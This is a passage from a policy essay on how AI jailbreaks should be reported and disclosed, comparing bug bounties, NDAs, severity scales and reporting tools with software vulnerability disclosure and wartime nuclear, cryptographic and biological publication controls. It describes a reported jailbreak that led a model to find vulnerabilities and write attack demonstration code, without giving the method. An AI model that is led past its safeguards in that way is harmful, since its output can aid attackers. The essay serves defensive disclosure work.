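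Willis expected the notices to bring some makers unwelcome attention, especially makers who supply nobody else and so gain nothing from it. Google also competes with several of the companies on the list. But the trial has continued, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* included reports sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, with deadlines on 28 January 2027. The trial is a useful precedent for AI because its notices disclose that a problem exists without including the information an attacker would need.

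### Spectre and Meltdown

An embargo is harder to keep when many companies have to help with the fix. Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, were flaws in how processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. This early work left traces that a malicious program could use to work out passwords and other secrets in memory. Chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to make changes.

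Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. It gave them an extension to 216 days, one of ten it had granted in 2,103 cases by 2025. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of Linux, and journalists worked out roughly what the changes were for, so the companies had to publish on 3 January. By then other research teams had independently found the same flaws.

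The companies had not told the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had not notified the government's computer emergency team because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. In its first advisory, it told users to replace their processors, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates. Intel had meanwhile reportedly warned some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and members of Congress wanted to know whether the Chinese government had learned of the flaws before the US government did.

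It is hard to show that leaving the government out did much damage, since there were no known attacks during the embargo. The companies could also argue that the secret leaked early even without officials in the group. But the government runs a great many computers with these processors, and a few weeks' notice would have let it plan. CERT/CC's mistaken advice is a small example of the harm done when the organization people turn to for an explanation learns about a flaw from the news.

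### Laws that bring the government in early

China and the European Union now require makers to report certain flaws to the state. The two laws differ in what triggers a report.

Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that sells network products in China must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. This applies whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether or not a patch exists. Under the same rules, researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

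A few months later, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a great deal of business software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and told the foundation that maintains Log4j, which was the right step by the standards of coordinated disclosure.

A government that hears about unpatched flaws could use them for spying before anyone can fix them. And if an international embargo group has to include a Chinese maker because its products have the flaw, the ministry will probably learn of it two days later.

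The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only once a maker learns that attackers are using the flaw, or that a severe security incident has occurred. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty has applied since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*), more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements take effect.

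The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a maker must report an exploited flaw even in a product it no longer supports, though it doesn't have to look for flaws in everything it ever sold. Makers file reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission, the national team that receives a report can, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries.

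Under the European trigger, makers only have to report flaws that some attackers already know about, which limits the harm that a leak from the government could do. But it also means that governments hear late. The Act would not have required makers to tell anyone about Spectre during the embargo, because nobody had evidence of attacks. Intel gave the same reason for staying silent. China's rule would have forced any maker it covered to report early, giving the state seven months with an unpatched flaw. A law could instead require early notice to an agency that only defends computers, but other countries would have to believe that the agency kept the details from its government's intelligence agencies.

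### How a jailbreak differs from a bug

Parts of the routine for disclosing software flaws work better for AI than for software. For example, Project Zero's extra 30 days would be largely unnecessary for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. The first difficulty in applying the routine to AI is the number of companies affected.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models to send a separate report to each organization. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The finder also has to coordinate a dozen publication dates, because the first company to announce its fix may alert attackers to the same weakness in the other companies' models.

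A second difficulty is that a fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete. In June 2026 Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Their finding led the US government to impose restrictions, and Anthropic suspended the model because of them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often when people are writing or debugging code. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

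Attackers can try more than once, so a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk should be lower, because Anthropic expects that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and because a hundred blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. It is unclear when an embargo on such a flaw should end, because the AI developer has to decide what success rate counts as a fix, while the router's maker can show that its patch removes the flaw.

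Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) concluded from differences like these that AI needs its own process, which they called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The alternative is to treat AI flaws as ordinary security flaws wherever possible. That works when a chatbot leaks another customer's data, a kind of problem security teams already handle, but it doesn't help much when a chatbot explains something dangerous to the person who asked.

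### Who decides how serious it is

Software companies disagree about severity too, but they have a common scoring system, and Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with a maker about how bad a flaw is. AI developers had no agreed scale when the Amazon report appeared. In that report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code to demonstrate an attack.

Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor, while the government had thought it serious enough to restrict the model. The comparison is good evidence about that particular report, but Anthropic was judging a report about a flaw in its own product and had a commercial interest in getting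 the restrictions lifted.

Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its program for giving defenders early access to powerful models. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Anthropic draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

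- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the answer to the first question is that the attacker gains nothing, the jailbreak is automatically rated CJS-0.

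The first question makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find the Log4j flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is sensible, but the scale measures the extra danger from one jailbreak, not the danger from the industry as a whole. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little and gets a low score.

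On the last question, ease of access, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while one that is already public scores the maximum. A secret jailbreak is less urgent, but Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast to respond, so a finder who stays quiet may get a slower answer than one who posts the jailbreak on social media. A publication deadline would correct this, because the developer would know when the jailbreak's score was going to rise.

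### The developers' reporting channels

For *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) checked the main developers' reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they find, and both require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

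| Channel | Who can use it | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | OpenAI grades it, and the finder needs consent to disclose it |
| Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Anthropic grades it, and the finder needs consent to disclose it |
| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | The finder can publish after agreeing on the timing |
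| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | Google sends no acknowledgement |
| An email address at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |
| Meta's disclosure program | Nobody with a jailbreak, which Meta excludes | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are both involved in this dispute, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and would presumably benefit from stronger rules for outside testing. But developers' own documents support much of their description. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside it without Anthropic's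 consent. Anthropic can store, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If she can't, the bounty pays the one person in a position to warn other companies to stay silent. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bounty program, asks why anyone would "sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them." CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of an NDA before they report a flaw through a bounty.

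Anthropic also grades reports privately, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion" to decide how much to pay. Although Gleave's organization has personal contacts at many developers, he still finds that they dispute how severe flaws are, choose their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has some reason to give a successful attack a low grade.

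Anthropic's newer cyber program is much closer to the software routine. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5, report it to other affected companies, and publish once the timing is settled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the suspension, since they see no reason to think cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous than biological ones, and the timing supports them. Another, better reason may be that developers can often patch a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, whereas accurate instructions for a biological weapon stay useful to an attacker.

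### The case for confidentiality, and Google's objection

Unlike a patched software flaw, a fixed jailbreak might still work on another company's model, or give somebody the idea for a variant that beats the new safeguard. Publishing it with the model's answers may also reveal part of the instructions for making a weapon. So there is a reasonable case for keeping some of this material secret permanently, and a paid program needs an enforceable way to do that.

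Not everything about a flaw has to stay secret. Policymakers can learn that a model failed, in what general area, and how long the repair took without seeing the text that caused the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover the full prompts and harmful outputs but allow a high-level account after a fix or an agreed period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. This seems right for most cases, though the developer and the finder would still argue about how much detail counts as high-level.

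Anthropic already accepts a deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software. Under its policy, it generally aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. Its position on biological jailbreaks is therefore an exception to this practice. The exception would be easier to defend if Anthropic published how many reports of these jailbreaks it receives and how long the fixes take.

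Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with what a model says. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that steal data or change a victim's account, but excludes jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that feedback from inside the product records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and train the whole model over the long term.

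The point about context is a good one, since most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed don't ask for context directly. But a feedback button attaches the context to a single answer, and someone who has found a general method needs somewhere to describe it. A form could ask for both the context and a description of the method.

Google is probably right that the fix needs long-term work if the goal is a model that no longer has the weakness, which nobody has managed to build. If the goal is to stop a particular method before criminals hear of it, developers can sometimes move fast. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention techniques that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic had its new classifier less than three weeks after the government acted on Amazon's report. That was one narrow jailbreak and the government was watching, so it shows what a motivated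 developer can do rather than what to expect ordinarily.

Slow fixes are also a weak reason to have no reporting channel. CERT/CC extends its disclosure deadline when a flaw requires changes to a standard, but it still wants to hear about the flaw.

### Legal protection for finders

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually have to ask a model for things its developer forbids. They can lose their accounts and may worry about being sued, even if they intend to report what they find. Ordinary security researchers often have a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs, so it isn't clear whether the promise covers people who report them.

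Longpre and many co-authors published a 2025 paper on flaw reports from third parties, meaning people outside the company that made the model. The paper came out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, workshop participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. Some of the same researchers had earlier argued that good-faith AI research deserved legal protection and that disclosure programs should accept safety problems as well as security ones.

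The proposals depend on each other. A researcher needs a reporting channel so that she has somebody to tell, and she needs a safe harbor because her report may give the company evidence that she broke its terms. A company's promise also binds only that company, so if she wants to check whether a jailbreak works on five developers' models, she needs permission from all five. She may need that check to know whom to warn.

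No company can waive criminal law either. Longpre and colleagues discuss reports about models that generate sexual images of children. Possessing the evidence can be a crime, so a researcher could commit an offense by attaching a screenshot to an honest report. Almost none of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed include instructions for finders on how to handle this.

### FLARE-AI and the route to CERT/CC

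Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026 to try to build shared infrastructure for reporting AI flaws. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

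A finder using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the material and directs her to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise the form shows only the fields relevant to her case, up to 30 in all, of which six are compulsory. It then produces a report that other organizations' computers can read and suggests recipients based on the affected models. She can download the report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the recipients she selects. By default FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

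Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it to CERT/CC through VINCE, the system it uses to coordinate software flaws. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team at Carnegie Mellon review the report and, if they think it warrants the work, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also assign a CVE number and publish an advisory. Unlike any developer's own program, CERT/CC could look at a flaw across all the companies and publish without needing any one of them to agree.

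Zhu and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organizations. The consultation behind it involved 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but companies that gave advice may not act on the reports they receive. There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, a question Longpre and colleagues list as future work.

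CERT/CC may not have much time to spare, either. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants said AI tools are finding so many software flaws that the people who check, number and fix them are under growing pressure. CERT/CC can decline reports when it is short of time, and jailbreaks will compete with router bugs for its attention. Its 45-day rule would also need some adjustment for biological jailbreaks, because publishing an unfixed one gives the public almost nothing it can use to protect itself, whereas the owner of a flawed router can unplug it. For those jailbreaks, CERT/CC could issue a notice like the one Project Zero now publishes in the first week, which names the product and the date but not the method.

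### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an organization specifically for jailbreaks. It would verify the identities of people who find jailbreaks, accept their reports all year, and grade the reports on a scale that developers helped write. Outside specialists would judge whether the dangerous answers obtained through a jailbreak were accurate. The organization would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share their fixes. Afterwards, it would let finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund financed by developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

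Developers already share some information about flaws in AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members can exchange it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to say publicly how much its members use the agreement. The Forum has no obvious reason to publish a finding that embarrasses all of its members.

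The main danger of a clearinghouse is that it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model in one place. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk for any system that centralizes unfixed flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. A clearinghouse can't do the same, because somebody has to see the jailbreak to grade it. It could delete each jailbreak after the developers received it, but then it couldn't check later whether the fix still worked.

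Notifying governments at the same time as developers would prevent a repeat of the Spectre embargo, though developers may resist it after what happened to Fable 5. Developers would also lose control of the publication date, and that loss of control is what made deadlines effective in software. Project Zero could impose its deadline without anyone's permission because it had found the flaws itself and was willing to publish them. A clearinghouse that depends on developers for money and cooperation would be less free to impose one, and its finders might be reluctant to publish a working biological jailbreak even if a developer had ignored them for a year.

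## Review before publication in physics, cryptography and biology

If publishing a finding would mainly help people build a weapon, a disclosure deadline is of little use, and someone has to decide whether to publish it at all. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all tried giving that decision to reviewers. The physicists eventually made this work, though a year late and during a war, while the other two fields had more trouble.

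### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began working in 1933 on how a chain reaction might release the energy inside atoms. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the plan, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. The patent also made them suspect that he wanted money.

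In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Leo Szilard urged physicists at Columbia University to keep their research on chain reactions secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if one would happen.

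On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot-Curie that there should be no publication if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. In the letter Weart describes, Szilard was more hesitant. He wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that nobody had decided anything, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

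The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the crucial number. He also thought the French would eventually have to join in withholding results, because the Americans could read French papers while keeping their own unpublished.

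At the end of March, Szilard's friends made a full proposal, which Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled to a friend on the Paris team. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but cooperated. The organizers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

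Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If somebody else published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. Because of a mistaken news report, they believed that the Washington group had announced their result before they did. Smyth gives a simpler reason in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project. He says Joliot-Curie apparently refused because of a single letter that an American had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

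The Columbia group gave up and published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. A British physicist warned his government, and in Germany two groups of physicists separately wrote to the authorities. Both countries then began official research programs. German chemists had discovered fission, so German physicists might well have reached the same point without the French paper. But withholding the results might have delayed them by some months.

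This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, even though only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the experiment in early 1939. Joliot-Curie wasn't being reckless, because he was right that nobody could build a bomb from ordinary uranium, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope that would work.

### The physicists' own censors

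After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. He suggested paying younger physicists who gave up publications, since they hadn't yet established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a committee meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

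Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He had also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep this quiet, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and he did. Later that year, German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they could never get enough of it.

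Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, but it is about the best evidence from any of these fields that withholding a result hurt an enemy. The benefit of withholding it depended on a German mistake that nobody in New York could have predicted. Secrecy also had a drawback, because the British didn't see the figure either and went on regarding carbon as a poor choice.

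In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element that could itself sustain a chain reaction. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unwittingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of that route without realizing it was relevant to fission. Szilard, who persuaded people one at a time, couldn't reach authors who didn't know their work was sensitive.

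Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin solved this problem by enlisting journal editors. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and proposed that it set up a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about June. Breit wrote to the editors asking them to send him any paper related to fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

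Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government involvement. The war was a large part of the reason. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but he changed his mind as German troops were overrunning France.

The paper announcing the discovery of plutonium was held back for years. The *Physical Review* didn't print it until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to an article quoted in karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*. Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed that both countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

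After the war, Congress replaced the voluntary system with a compulsory one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if the person who thinks of it has no government job and works only from library books.

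Courts have rarely seriously tested the US Atomic Energy Act's limits on publishing nuclear weapons information. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain an order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Even this strict law only delayed publication once several people outside government had worked out the information.

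### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s, most serious cryptographers in the United States worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then university researchers began inventing strong codes. Martin Hellman's group at Stanford found a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a public line. Hellman had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which areas of research to avoid.

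In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium that included papers on cryptography, and warned that publishing them could break arms export law. Meyer turned out to be an NSA employee. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to forbid publication. Export law was vaguer. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that export rules restricted technical data as well as equipment, and that a talk at an open meeting in the United States could count as an export if foreigners might hear it.

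The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support them, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress anything, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. Because of his letter, researchers who had broken no law still had to get legal advice before giving a talk.

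George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. The following year the government ordered him to keep the invention secret, which made it a crime for him to discuss his own work. The government withdrew the order within a couple of months, after he and his university protested.

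The NSA also wanted to fund research on computer codes itself, as Landau describes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. In August 1980 the *New York Times* reported that the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, had blocked money for such work. Researchers who took the NSA's money might also have had to let the agency review their work.

Inman wanted an agreement rather than a fight, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of academics and NSA staff to work one out. In 1981 the group proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. A small committee would hear disputes, but authors could publish regardless of its decision.

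Davida, a member of the group, dissented from its report. He argued that the NSA hadn't shown that open research did any harm, and that restrictions would damage neighboring areas of computer science and be futile, because foreign researchers could publish the same results. Businesses and individuals were starting to keep sensitive information on computers and needed good codes to protect it, so American restrictions would leave them less secure.

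Some authors did submit papers, but the process could go wrong. In 1989, for example, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, describing two new codes. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

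The scheme seems to have fallen out of use more through neglect than by decision. Authors lost nothing by ignoring it, and researchers abroad had never agreed to it. Demand from banks and software companies also drew far more people into the field than the NSA could have tracked. In 1996 academic and government cryptographers were still arguing about export rules and review clauses in research contracts.

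The NSA was also an awkward choice of reviewer because it reads other people's messages, and a paper that helped the public protect their messages could make that work harder. The agency therefore saw danger in the protection that almost everyone else wanted from the research. Publication probably helped defenders more than attackers here, since the codes that the university researchers published now protect online shopping and banking.

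### The bird flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It didn't spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both studies. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

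The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out key details, because it was worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release of the altered viruses. The recommendation wasn't binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals delayed publication, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. NIH said it was working on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

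On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together flu experts, journal editors and officials, most of whom favored publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to examine revised versions. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should appear in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some further revision.

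People disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. NIH said that the board had seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought members now understood the work's value for public health. Very few mutations separated viruses already circulating in birds from one that could spread between mammals, so health officials needed to know which mutations to look for. Fouchier's revised paper also made clear that, contrary to what many people had assumed, the ferrets that caught his virus through the air hadn't died of it.

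Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, gave a less flattering explanation, complaining to NIH that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favored publication. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this mattered, but NIH was in an uncomfortable position because it had both funded the experiments and organized the review of whether they were too dangerous to publish.

Redacting the papers had also become less attractive. NIH still had no working system for sharing the missing details with flu researchers around the world. Without one, redaction would have hidden the mutations from the health officials who were supposed to watch for them.

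NIH accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. Kawaoka was then free to publish, and his paper appeared in *Nature* in early May. But the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). He applied for an export license under protest and received it within days. *Science* published his paper in June, about eight months after the journals had received the two papers.

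The review improved both papers and gave governments time to write new rules. It probably did little to keep the knowledge from anyone determined to get it. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript, so the idea was public and the board could protect only the details. The board might have had more influence if it had seen the proposals before the scientists did the experiments.

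### Horsepox by mail order

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus from mail-ordered pieces of DNA. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and isn't known to be a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which now officially exists in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Anyone who could build horsepox from its published genetic sequence could probably build smallpox in the same way. Scientists had made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, with DARPA funding, but poxviruses are much larger and harder to assemble.

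Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in November 2016. The committee noted in its report that the work hadn't required exceptional skill, much money or much time. The public heard about it in 2017. *Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its dual-use research committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

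Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to make a safer smallpox vaccine, had paid for the horsepox project. US rules on dual-use research didn't cover it. Those rules applied to institutions with US government funding and to a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins, which didn't include horsepox.

Critics objected that the paper gave would-be attackers a recipe and that the world already had smallpox vaccines. Evans thought that synthesis on this scale was obviously coming and that governments needed to know it was possible. Both arguments seem sound, and they apply to different parts of the paper. Governments could have learned that somebody had built the virus even if the paper had left out the steps. Two journals turned the paper down, but a third was still free to print all of it, so the most permissive journal decided whether it was published.

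### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, and living things generally use only one of the two. For example, all known life builds its proteins from left-handed components. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite versions throughout. Nobody can make them yet, but several laboratories have worked on parts of the problem.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. If it escaped from a laboratory, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists also released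 a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

The group that warned about mirror cells consulted widely before it published anything. Its members included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Some researchers who had hoped to build mirror cells also joined and helped write the warning, although people with a stake in research are usually the hardest to persuade of its dangers. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

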